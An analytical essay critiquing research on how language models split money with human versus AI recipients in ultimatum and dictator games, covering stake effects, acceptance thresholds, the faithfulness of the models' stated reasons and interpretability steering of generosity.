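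Llama 3.2 offered 50% to an AI and 82.5% to a person, so its entire gap lies above the even split. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, no responder refuses half, so the extra 32.5 points do not make acceptance more likely. Mistral's offers of 52% and 67% are also above half. Expected rejection can explain these two gaps only if the language models are badly wrong about how people respond, which is possible. In the abstract of a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the very generous offers to acceptance risk, and the next section checks this against the reasons the models wrote.

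Gemma and Llama 3.3, by contrast, offered more to an AI than to a person. Gemma offered an AI 27.5% and a person 20%, and Llama 3.3 offered an AI about 94% and a person about 73%. A proposer trying to maximize its own money would do this only if it expected AI systems to reject offers that people would accept. Even that expectation would not explain Llama 3.3's offers, which were far above half for both recipients.

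### The gap at $10 and at $10,000

Most of the models offered a different share when the sum was larger. With the four prompts pooled, each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the share offered by about 13 percentage points in Llama 3.2, 9 in Llama 3.3 and 5 in both DeepSeek and Mistral. It raised Gemma's offers by about 6 points and had no clear effect on GPT-5 mini's. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the best share to offer doesn't depend on the sum, because multiplying all the money by 1,000 multiplies every utility by 1,000.

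Pooling the results hides how differently the models treated people and AI systems as the sum grew. Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression fits a separate straight line for each prompt, with a starting value at $10 and a fixed change for every tenfold increase. When DeepSeek plays for itself against an AI, its fitted offer is 54% at $10 and falls by 16 points with each tenfold increase, to 38% at $100, 22% at $1,000 and 6% at $10,000. Against a person, its fitted offer is 50% at every sum. DeepSeek's fitted offer to a person is therefore 4 points lower than its offer to an AI at $10, but 44 points higher at $10,000.

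The same arithmetic gives these gaps for all six models when each plays for itself. Every entry is calculated from the published coefficients and rounded to whole points.

| Model | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | +8 | +10 | +12 | +13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −39 | −18 | +3 | +24 |
| DeepSeek 32B | −4 | +12 | +28 | +44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +21 | −11 | −43 | −75 |
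| Mistral 7B | +21 | +17 | +13 | +9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +13 | +26 | +39 | +52 |

Gemma's average gap of −7.5 points poorly describes its offers at any of the four sums. Its fitted offer to an AI falls from 50% to 5% as the sum grows, while its offer to a person rises from 11% to 29%. An experiment using only $10 would suggest that Gemma strongly favours AI systems, while one using only $10,000 would suggest that it favours people. Testing Llama 3.3 at those two sums would suggest the opposite preferences.

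Proposers might have expected fewer rejections, which could explain some of this. A proposer could reason that hardly anyone turns down $600 just because the other side keeps $9,400. But that reasoning applies to people at least as much as to AI systems, and DeepSeek's offers to people did not fall.

The straight lines also don't show whether offers changed gradually or suddenly as the sum grew. Suppose that DeepSeek offered an AI half of $10 and of $100, and 10% of the two larger sums. The best-fitting line through those four points starts at 54% and ends at 6%, the same as the published line. The real gap would then be zero at the two smaller sums and 40 points at the two larger ones, and the −4 at $10 would be an artifact of the fit. The published coefficients are therefore consistent with either a sudden switch of this kind or a gradual decline. Assuming a straight line is risky because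 Polachek and colleagues found that ultimatum offers fell steadily with the sum in only one of their ten models, and were stable or moved up and down in the other nine.

A linear fit can also produce impossible numbers. Llama 3.3's fitted offer to a person is 113% of $10, or $11.30, because a straight line cannot flatten when offers reach 100%. If a model offers everything at small sums and much less at large ones, the line that fits best overall overshoots at the low end. The less detailed regression has the same problem, with a fitted offer of 101.7% when Llama 3.3 faces an AI and the sum is $10. Araujo and Uhlig reasonably interpret that figure as complete altruism.

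Capping the 113% at 100% shrinks Llama 3.3's gap at $10 from +21 to about +8. Its gap of −75 at $10,000 is even less reliable, because the model may have given no usable answer to one of the two prompts at that sum. Its results include 1,500 answers, exactly 100 fewer than Gemma's. Araujo and Uhlig don't report which answers are missing, but the two regressions give some indication. Both must reproduce the average offer in each prompt, and for Llama 3.3 facing an AI they agree on that average only if the sums being split in the retained answers average $100 on a logarithmic scale. With equal numbers of answers at all four sums, the average sum would be $316. The simplest explanation is that all 100 answers at $10,000 are missing. Offers of 90% at $10 and of 100% at $100 and $1,000 would then give exactly the published line, and the −75 would be an extrapolation to a sum with no data on AI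 responders.

Llama 3.3's offers to people probably fall a long way as the sum rises, since that trend is based on answers centred where they should be. The direction of the change in the gap between its offers to people and to AI models is therefore more believable than the size of the change.

### When the money belongs to a user

Llama 3.3 changed most when it advised a user. For a mid-range sum, its fitted offer fell from 94% to 3% for an AI and from about 73% to 18% for a person. GPT-5 mini also became less generous to both, recommending 1% for an AI and 4% for a person. DeepSeek cut its offer to an AI from 30% to 10% but still recommended almost half for a person.

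One explanation is that the model treats its own share as worthless but the user's share as worth protecting. Llama 3.3 would then give up nothing it values by being generous to AI systems, so its generosity would be weak evidence of how it values them. The advisory answers, where the same model recommends giving an AI hardly anything, are a better guide to how such a model will handle a firm's money.

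The advisory prompts also allow a rough check on whether regard for humans produces the gap. Suppose a model gives more weight to a human's dollar than to an AI's, and nothing else affects its offers. When the money belongs to a human user instead of the model, each dollar given away counts as a larger loss, whoever receives it. Offers to people and to AI systems should then fall by a similar amount, leaving the gap about the same.

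None of the six models fits this well. The gap grew by 17 points in DeepSeek, went from −22 to +15 in Llama 3.3, and nearly disappeared in Mistral and Llama 3.2. In GPT-5 mini it fell from 11 points to 3, possibly only because offers of 1% and 4% can't go much lower.

Gemma's advice is stranger than any of these. When the sum is $10, its fitted recommendation is to offer roughly nothing to either kind of responder. When the sum is $10,000, it is to offer 86% (about $8,600) to an AI but only 7% (about $700) to a person. It is hard to think of a preference or a belief about rejection that would lead to this advice. It seems at least as likely that Gemma misreads the word "distribute" only in some combinations of prompt and sum.

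Llama 3.2 probably doesn't treat human and AI responders equally, even though its advisory gap is only +1.4. Judging by the published coefficients, the model gave usable answers about an AI responder only at $10 and $100. At $10, the fitted recommendation is 100% for an AI and 85% for a person, a gap of −15. At $100, it is 50% for an AI and 70% for a person, a gap of +20.

The advisory prompts change the wording as well as who owns the money. They call the game "an economic problem", which could steer a model towards the textbook answer of offering as little as possible. They also have the model say what the user *should* propose, rather than what it proposes itself. Either change could lower offers even if the model has no loyalty to the user. Calling the game an economic problem in a prompt where the model plays for itself would show how much of the drop comes from that wording.

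Araujo and Uhlig also compare prompts in which both players are human with prompts in which both are AI systems. Llama 3.3's offer is 76.6 points lower when both are human, and DeepSeek's is 16.6 points higher. The proposer changes along with the responder, so these differences can't be attributed to the responder alone.

### Are models usually more generous to people?

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models usually propose more generous splits to humans than to AI models. Four of the six models did so when playing for themselves and five did when advising, although three of those five advisory gaps were below 3 points. Six models is a small sample, however. If each model were equally likely to offer more to humans or to AI models, at least four of the six would offer more to humans about a third of the time.

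The small standard errors in the paper don't help with this, because they measure only how much the results would vary if someone sent the same prompts to the same model again. DeepSeek's gap of 20.0 points, for example, has a standard error of 0.66. That doesn't include how much the gap would change with another wording, since each combination of proposer and responder had only one. DeepSeek answers the same prompt in much the same way every time, so hundreds more repetitions would shrink the standard error but add very little information. In Polachek and colleagues' study, repeating a single instruction moved some ultimatum offers by 15 to 30 points, as much as most of the gaps here.

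Discarded answers may also bias the results, since they seem to be spread unevenly across the prompts. Most models had a limit of 200 tokens for the explanation and the numbers together, and the results exclude any answer that was incomplete when it reached the limit. If cautious offers tend to come with long explanations, for example, the remaining answers will make the models look too generous. A table of how many answers were kept for each prompt and sum would let readers judge how much this matters.

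The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Four of the five open models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B dates from 2023. GPT-5 mini is the only commercial model among the six. When it plays for itself, its gap has the same sign at every sum, but the gap is small enough that expected rejection could explain it.

Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer products (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro), using the same four sums and the same four pairings of human and AI players. All five offered more when the responder was human, by 4 to 25 points, which makes the direction of the original result more credible. The pattern held when the model was not acting for a user. If the products were independent, all five would favor humans by chance only about 3% of the time, but two are from Google and may not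 be.

Average offers in the replication were between 30% and 47%, close to what people offer. None of the five products gave most of the money away, and none offered as little as GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.3 gave away nearly all the money, but this may be a peculiarity of some open models or of how they interpreted the prompts. Offers in this range also make expected rejection a more plausible explanation of the gap between offers to humans and to AI models, because much of that gap can fall below an even split, where rejection is more likely.

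Another researcher who repeated the replication a month later might get different answers, because product names such as "ChatGPT" cover many model versions and companies add their own instructions to consumer products. Gu reports ten repetitions of each configuration and 6,832 proposer decisions. Five products, four pairings and four sums with ten repetitions make only 800 decisions, so the total must include other variations or repeated runs.

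Other recent ultimatum experiments can't settle the matter because they don't vary whether the responder is labelled human or AI. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* pairs the proposer with "another player". In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of model agents divide $10 in each of 2,700 games, with up to five rounds of offers per game. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two of their models, DeepSeek 32B and Llama 3.3, are also in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. Adding a human or AI label to those games would be a simple way to test whether the gap remains when the model has an assigned character.

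### Do people offer less to an AI?

If people make lower offers to AI systems than to humans, a model could learn to do the same by imitating them. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested for lower offers to AI among 2,234 participants in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide, and any two members could agree on a split. The screen labeled the other players as human or AI, but all of them were human.

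When players identified as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave the human opponent an average of 3.33 of the 12 points (28%) and the AI opponent 2.39 (20%), a gap of about 8 percentage points. In a statistical model covering all proposers in mixed groups, the estimated gap is 0.73 points, or about 6 percentage points. The comparison with two-player games is loose, because a proposer in this game needs only one of the two opponents to agree and can risk offering the other little.

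Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that the AI players acted on behalf of a human. Players labelled human earned more per round than those labelled AI, by £0.160 when the AI players were described as independent and by £0.148 when they were described as acting for a human. The researchers found little evidence that the description mattered, though their data don't rule out a modest effect.

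Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) report in *Ultimatum bargaining* that participants in a standard ultimatum game generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, or between algorithms that imitated people and algorithms that maximised earnings. However, participants were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

The human evidence is mixed, and the one clear gap in offers is 6 to 8 points. Models imitating people could explain gaps of that size, including the smaller ones in Gu's replication. Imitation is a less convincing explanation for the 32.5-point gap in Llama 3.2 or the 20-point gap in DeepSeek, unless those models exaggerate what people do.

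### Does alignment training make models generous?

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback made some models too polite, so that they give away more than half. All the models except DeepSeek are "instruct" versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. These versions' average offers range from 7.5% to 67.9%, so this general kind of training doesn't make a model generous by itself.

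Other researchers attribute nearly opposite results to the same training. Gu argues that it has pulled offers towards human norms, and that models now behave as if they were human. Yadav and colleagues suspect that it keeps agents from acting as greedily or as selflessly as their instructions require. The training may affect different models differently. But if it can explain extreme offers, moderate offers and a reluctance to go to extremes, then citing it as the cause doesn't help much in predicting what the next model will do.

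The most direct test would compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version its developer later trained to be an assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs on how well each model predicted more than 10,000 decisions by people in games that included bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons in games with several rounds. In one-shot games, the trained version usually predicted better, by about four to one.

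Those results concern predictions about people, and a model's own offers could follow a different pattern. In the one-shot games, the trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a one-shot ultimatum game, the standard equilibrium is a tiny offer that the responder accepts. If the same shift carried over to the models' own offers, training would make the models less generous, which would count against the politeness hypothesis.

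Base models often ramble when asked a question, so many of their answers would be unusable. Shapira and colleagues' method would also solve this problem. The researchers gave each model the start of a formatted answer and read off the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They dropped pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices. An experimenter could do the same with a short list of possible offers, and would not have to discard answers that ran too long.

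Researchers can also change a model's training deliberately. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on invented articles about how people use AI assistants. The articles described the same tasks, but in one set users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The copies then played the trust game from Xie and colleagues' study.

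Copies that had read about helpful users sent more to an unfamiliar person than copies that had read about exploitative users. The difference was smaller when the other player was an AI agent, so the helpful-user copies had a larger gap between what they sent to people and what they sent to AI agents. Training text about human motives can therefore change how differently a model treats people and AI systems, even if the text doesn't mention dividing money. The helpful-user copies also expected more money back, which may explain part of this effect. Kumar and colleagues also ran a dictator version. In it, the helpful-user copies gave more on average to a person who uses an AI assistant, but results for the exploitative-user copies varied a lot between training runs.

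Both groups of copies sent more to strangers than the original Qwen model did, so the extra training seems to have raised giving regardless of what the articles described. A test of the politeness hypothesis would need a control for this, such as a copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

A study of how training affects these offers would also have to measure generosity and the human–AI gap separately. If the assistant version of a model offered both people and AI systems 20 points more than the base version did, perhaps because training had made it polite to everyone, training would explain the added generosity but not the gap. If it offered 20 points more only to people, across several wordings and at both $10 and $10,000, the case for a training effect on the gap would be strong. The study would still have to rule out that the model offers people more because it expects them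 to reject low offers. It could do this by having both versions play the dictator game, in which recipients cannot reject an offer.

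## The reasons models give, checked against what they would accept

Araujo and Uhlig asked models to divide money in the ultimatum game and explain each split. The models usually justified very generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. If that is the real reason, the extra money that some models offer to people is a precaution rather than kindness. The explanation can be checked against the smallest share the same models said they would accept. It fits those answers reasonably well for offers of up to half and badly for larger ones.

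### Three kinds of explanation

Araujo and Uhlig sorted the explanations into three families but did not count how many belonged to each.

In one group of explanations, which accompanies the most generous offers, models present rejection as the main risk. They recommend giving up money to make acceptance more likely, and mention fairness mostly as a means to that end. They cite any uncertainty about what the responder needs or would accept as a reason to give more. Mistral, advising a user who had $10 to split with an AI, recommended "keeping $1 for myself and distributing $9 to the AI model".

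Another group of rationales uses backward induction, which means working out the last move of a game first, to arrive at the minimal offer to a responder who only wants money. GPT-5 mini recommended 1% for this reason. Many of these rationales add that offering exactly zero is risky because the responder loses nothing by refusing, or that a real responder might punish an unfair offer.

The remaining family appeals to equity, whether the responder is a person or an AI system. DeepSeek justified an even split of $10 by saying it would maximise the total for both sides, since both would have an incentive to accept. But every accepted split pays out the same $10, so this argument equally supports any other offer the responder would accept.

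Rejection comes up in all three families. They differ mainly in how much the responder supposedly requires, from almost nothing to almost everything.

The models also misused game theory. Some called the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, although a rejection leaves both with nothing. Others recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy of copying the other player's previous move, in a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also count it as a mistake to call an altruistic split a Nash equilibrium, but it can be one. If a responder is set on refusing anything below 90%, the proposer does best by offering 90%, and neither player gains by changing only their own choice. However, this equilibrium rests on a threat that isn't credible, because a responder who wants money would take a lower offer once it had been made.

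### What the models would accept

In the responder prompts, a person or another AI model is about to propose a division, and the model being tested gives the lowest share it would accept, as a number between 0 and 1. The table shows each model's average threshold across all prompts and its thresholds when it acts for itself. The two middle columns are calculated from the published regression, using a sum in the middle of the range.

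| Model | Average threshold | From an AI | From a person | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 28% | 3% | −25.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 18% | 8% | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 16.5% | 13% | 20% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 8% | 52% | +43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 48% | 48% | +0.3 |

All the differences except Mistral's are statistically significant.

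A model with more regard for humans should offer them more and accept less from them, because a refusal costs the proposer money too. None of the six models clearly does both. Llama 3.2 offers people far more than it offers AI systems, but it also demands about 43 points more from them. DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini show the same pattern on a smaller scale, while Gemma offers people less and demands less from them. Llama 3.2 in particular seems to apply a norm of at least half when the other player is labeled a person, whether it is proposing or responding, but it will accept very little from an AI.

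Llama 3.3's published coefficients are consistent with the model demanding $1 from a person at every sum, even $10,000, and $1 from an AI when the sum is $10 or $100 but half when it is $1,000 or $10,000. The 25-point difference is therefore an average of no difference at the two smaller sums and about 50 points at the two larger ones. The $1 demand looks like the textbook answer, "the smallest possible amount", in whole dollars. It is unclear why the model would apply it to people at every sum but to AI systems only at small ones.

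Acting for a user also changed the thresholds, but not consistently across studies. All of Araujo and Uhlig's six models except Llama 3.2 would accept less on average for a human user than for themselves. Gu found the opposite in all five consumer chatbots, whose thresholds were 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a human. In every chatbot, those thresholds also fell as the sum grew, as one would expect if losing $1,000 matters more to a responder than losing $1.

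### Does avoiding rejection explain the offers?

A model could use the lowest offer it would accept itself as an estimate of what another AI will accept. Araujo and Uhlig make this assumption when they calculate how much money the models lose. The best offer would then equal that minimum, since a lower offer would be rejected and a higher one would give away more than necessary.

For models acting for themselves, a first comparison of offers and acceptance thresholds can be calculated from the fitted straight lines. At $10, every model offers an AI more than it would itself accept from one, by between 9 percentage points (GPT-5 mini) and 89 (Llama 3.3). At $10,000, DeepSeek's fitted offer is 6% and its threshold is about 9%, while Gemma's are 5% and 16%, so, taken literally, each of these two models would reject its own offer.

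But the lines are too crude to support that conclusion. Three of the models gave mostly round numbers and rarely varied them, so the published coefficients and payoff figures are enough to work out their typical answers at each sum. The values below reproduce those figures to within rounding.

| Model and role | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek offers an AI | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
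| DeepSeek accepts from an AI | 10% | 30% | no data | about 0% |
| Gemma offers an AI | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma accepts from an AI | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 offers an AI | 90% | 100% | 100% | no data |
| Llama 3.3 accepts from an AI | 10% | 1% | 50% | 50% |

On these values, DeepSeek's own offer at $10,000 is well above the minimum it would accept, and Gemma's is exactly at its minimum. The only one of its own offers that Gemma would reject is 10% of $1,000. The values also suggest that DeepSeek's offers to an AI dropped suddenly between $100 and $1,000 rather than gradually, which the fitted line had left unclear.

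The rejection explanation fails most clearly for Llama 3.3. A proposer who offers 100% keeps nothing whether or not the responder accepts, so it gains nothing by avoiding rejection. Llama 3.3's offer of $9 out of $10 could in principle be meant to avoid rejection, but only if it expected an AI to turn down $8 when it would itself take $1. Llama 3.3 may also have misread the word "distribute" in the answer format, in which case neither explanation applies. Mistral's recommendation of $9 has a similar problem, because Mistral would accept about $4.70 of $10 from a person when it plays for itself.

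DeepSeek's and Gemma's offers at the smaller sums are more reasonable as protection against rejection. At $100, Gemma offers 40%, only 10 points above its own threshold, and DeepSeek offers 50%, which is 20 points above its own. A cautious proposer might well give up that much to be safe.

These comparisons are limited because the proposer and responder questions came in separate conversations, and a model may not expect other AI systems to resemble it. A mismatch could mean that the model was not thinking about rejection, or that it expected a more demanding responder than itself. Stating the responder's threshold in the prompt would distinguish the two. If the prompt said that the responder would accept anything above 20%, a proposer worried about rejection should offer little more than that.

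Half of the ten models Polachek and colleagues tested gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer, than in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection can't be what made those five generous. The other five fit the rejection explanation, DeepSeek-R1 most clearly. Its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, but it also made larger offers, which it almost never did in the dictator game. In its chain of thought, the model reasons explicitly about how little it can offer without risking rejection, so its stated reason matches its behaviour.

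Araujo and Uhlig's revised claim that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk" therefore fairly summarizes what the models wrote, but it is a weak explanation of why they offered more than half.

### How much money the models give up

Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much each proposer loses by not offering exactly the responder's threshold. If t is the threshold and the proposer offers a share s, the most it could have kept is 1 − t. The forgone share of the payoff is then

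(s − t)/(1 − t) if s is at least t, and 100% if s is below t.

The threshold t is the smallest share the responder will accept. For an AI responder, it is the model's own average threshold for that sum and pairing of players, and for a human responder it is always 25%. Llama 3.2 offers a person 82.5% on average when it plays for itself, so it keeps 17.5% when it could have kept 75%, giving up 76.7% of its possible payoff.

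| Model | For itself, AI responder | For itself, human responder | For a user, AI responder | For a user, human responder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 32B | 27.7% | not given | 100.0% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.6% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.2% | 76.7% | 55.6% | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3% | 96.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
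| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 64.7% | 45.4% | 58.4% |

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models are not trying to maximise the proposer's payoff, and that they generally lose more when the responder is human. The numbers support the broad conclusion, but some of them are weak evidence of how generous the models are.

GPT-5 mini, for example, appears to lose about eight times as much against a person as against an AI when it plays for itself. But its offers to people average only about 18%, below the assumed threshold. An accepted offer can't lose the model more than the share it offers, so a loss this large means at least two-fifths of its offers must have been counted as rejected. An 18% offer loses the entire payoff if people insist on 25%, but only about 9% of the possible payoff if they would accept 10%. Real responders have different thresholds, and a calculation that used the chance of acceptance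 at each offer would avoid this sudden jump in the estimated loss.

The measure also can't distinguish giving too much from giving too little, because giving everything away and offering nothing both count as a loss of 100%. Working backwards again suggests that Llama 3.3 offered a person 90% of $10, everything at $100 and $1,000, and nothing at $10,000. These values also weaken the evidence that Llama 3.3 favours AI systems. It made the same offers to people and to AI systems at the three sums where data for both exist. Its human–AI gap of −22 points apparently comes from the zero offer at $10,000, which has no AI counterpart.

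There also seems to be an error in the handling of ties. The formula counts an offer equal to the threshold as accepted. When Llama 3.3 advises a user who faces an AI, its recommendations fit a flat offer of $1 at every sum, which is exactly what it would accept from a person. It should therefore forgo nothing, but the published figure is 50%, which results from counting half of the ties as rejections. Rounding is the likely cause, because computers store numbers such as 0.1 inexactly and the average of many copies can come out slightly too high. With ties accepted, Gemma's losses against AI responders would fall from 64.7% to about 40% when it plays for itself, and from 86.4% to about 36% when it advises a user. The correction supports the claim that models lose more to humans, because Gemma's losses against people would look larger by comparison.

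The five consumer chatbots in Gu's replication give up between 25% and 63% of the feasible payoff. Their offers average 30–47%, so if Gu used the same formula, the 63% loss must come partly from offers that were too low to meet the threshold.

### Do the explanations report causes?

A model's explanation can fit its offer even if it has nothing to do with how the model chose that offer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect a model's decision process, from plausible ones, which only sound reasonable. Avoiding rejection is a very plausible reason for a generous offer. Economists have used it for decades to explain how people play, so a model could easily have learned to give it for any generous offer.

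One way to measure the faithfulness of a model's explanation is to change a single detail of the prompt. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a character named Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model judges the behaviour. The researchers then add only the word "secretly". The new explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgement changes, and leave it out otherwise.

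DeepSeek offered half of $10,000 to a person and 10% to an AI, so a faithful explanation of the 10% should mention that the responder is an AI. Araujo and Uhlig don't report how often the explanations do. They observe that many models moved away from even splits when the sum or the opponent changed, while continuing to write about fairness. An explanation that mentions only fairness leaves out what changed the offer, so it isn't faithful. Anyone with the saved answers could count how many explanations mention the recipient's label. A mention wouldn't prove that the label affected the offer, because the model may be repeating a word from its prompt, but an explanation that omits the label despite a 40-point change would be hard to defend as faithful.

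Explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a second model could predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. Predictions improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model tested, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Weak models tended to give less faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not reliably more faithful. The explanations of Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B therefore call for extra caution, since these were the two smallest models in the ultimatum experiment. They were also two of the most generous.

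The same idea can be used to informally check the explanations models gave in the ultimatum game. Someone who read GPT-5 mini's argument for offering the minimum would correctly expect small offers at every sum. From DeepSeek's argument for splitting $10 evenly, a reader would expect it to split $10,000 evenly too. That prediction holds when the responder is a person, but is off by 40 percentage points when the responder is an AI.

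*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that models' explanations are unlikely to come from introspection and that a faithful explanation would require a model to separate making a decision from explaining it. It also criticises the existing tests, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. This objection is weaker here because most models in the ultimatum experiment gave nearly the same answer every time.

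In that experiment, the experimenters asked for the explanation before the amounts. A language model writes each word based on all the earlier ones, so a paragraph about the danger of rejection could itself raise the offer that follows. The explanation would then partly cause the offer, but only because the experimenters asked for it.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that rating their emotions first made both people and models punish more in a game. An observer with 10 points saw how a dictator had divided 30 points with someone else, and could spend up to 9 points to wipe out the dictator's earnings. In some runs, the observer first rated its emotional state on two numerical scales. The ratings increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, while the increase in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was about the same as in people. Asking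 a proposer for its reasons may likewise change what it offers, which could be tested by running the ultimatum prompts without the request for an explanation.

Researchers can also test a motive without asking about it. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, followed up an earlier finding that ChatGPT-3.5 tends to give away half in the dictator game, which looked like fairness. They multiplied the gift before it reached the recipient. Suppose each dollar given becomes $2. A giver who wants equal payoffs now gives $3.33 of $10, which leaves both players with $6.67. A giver who picks half because it is the obvious number (a focal point) still gives $5. An altruist may give more, because each dollar now does more good. The focal point explained ChatGPT-3.5's choices better than fairness did, while altruism better explained those of the newer ChatGPT-4o. If ChatGPT-3.5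 had said it split the money evenly to be fair, that explanation would probably have been wrong.

Araujo and Uhlig warn that the rationales don't reliably show how a model produced its offer. Yet they use the rationales to argue that the models are not just copying published experimental results, and to confirm that the altruistic offers are not errors. A model could copy a result without mentioning it, or write a sensible rationale and then give a mistaken number. Both conclusions may be true, but they need other evidence.

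### Changing a model's generosity from the inside

A more direct approach is to alter a model's internal computation and see whether it gives a different amount. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does this for the dictator game with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

The researchers first compared two prompts that differ in one word, describing the model as either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". On average, the model gave away 49.1% of $100 under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. These averages are weighted by the probability the model assigned to each possible amount, so they don't depend on which amount it happened to pick.

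As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The difference between the two prompts at a given layer is

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

The individual numbers in δ are hard to interpret, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites h as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Each feature has a direction d, and δ·d measures how much the generous–selfish difference lies along it. They kept the features that scored highly, and with the same sign, across the original pair of prompts and eight variations with other sums or wordings. This left 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total, most of them in the middle layers.

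To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced the features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. They did this separately for features more active in multi-step reasoning tasks and for features more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Replacing the reasoning-related features cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, a little under two-fifths of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. The cut was 1.0 point for the quick-judgement features and 0.6 for a random selection of unclassified ones. The reverse replacement raised giving under the selfish prompt.

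They also combined the differences in feature activity into a single direction, f, and added it to the model's internal state while it read a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf

A positive α moved gifts towards an even split and a negative α moved them towards zero. The same direction also changed behavior in other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept. Greater generosity alone should not make a responder more demanding, so the direction may have more to do with even splits than with kindness.

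This is much stronger evidence of causation than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the features and the gifts changed with them. It is less clear what the features represent. They come from contrasting instructions to be generous with instructions to be selfish, so they may be part of how the model plays an assigned character. Steering could change the neutral gift even if these features don't normally determine it.

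The labels for the features are also rough. The researchers classified features by the words that each one makes more likely. Their list for self-interest includes "0", "small" and "cannot", and their list for fairness includes "40", "50" and "60". In a task where the answer is a number, a feature that favours low numbers would therefore count as self-interested. As a check, they steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But a puzzle has a right answer, which the model might still give despite a push towards low numbers. Asking how much to invest in a risky asset would be a harder test, since the question has no right answer and involves nobody else. The researchers did steer the model in tasks about risk and about waiting for money, but they did so to look for links with generosity, not to check the labels.

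These prompts don't vary the recipient, and the model answers with only a number, so the experiment doesn't test the human–AI gap or the model's explanations. The same method could be used to study both. An experimenter could record a model's features when the prompt says "a person" and insert them into a prompt that says "another artificial intelligence model". If the offer rose to the human level, the features responsible might show whether the label had affected the offer through fairness, expected rejection or something else. The experimenter could then ask the model for its reasons and check whether they had changed along with the offer.

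## Whether an AI recipient is treated as having a use for the money

One argument for giving an AI none of the money is that an AI has no needs and a gift matters only if it does the recipient some good, so nobody owes an AI a share. A model that reasons this way might offer just as little to a human who had no use for money.

An AI recipient's lack of use for money is a reason to keep it only if the giver has a use for it. When one AI divides $10 with another, neither has needs, so every split is equally pointless. Keeping everything makes sense when the money belongs to a person, as it does when a model advises a user. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 advised users to offer an AI almost nothing, but they also cut their offers to people, who have a use for money.

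The claim that an AI has no needs is open to dispute. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews the evidence that language models have something like good and bad states. It discusses work by Ren and colleagues, who fitted numerical values to models' choices between experiences. Simple readouts of the models' internal activity predicted those choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for values fitted directly to the choices. Ren and colleagues conclude that the values are more than an artifact of the output text. They may be right, but a model could learn an internal ranking of experiences from human writing without anything being good or bad for it. Even if an AI does have interests, money might not serve any of them.

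The argument can also fail for an AI with no needs. The AI may be holding the money for a person or firm that has a use for it. Or it may be owed a fair share because it is the other player, regardless of need. For example, a person and a chess program normally take turns playing white in a match, even though people don't think the program minds which color it plays.

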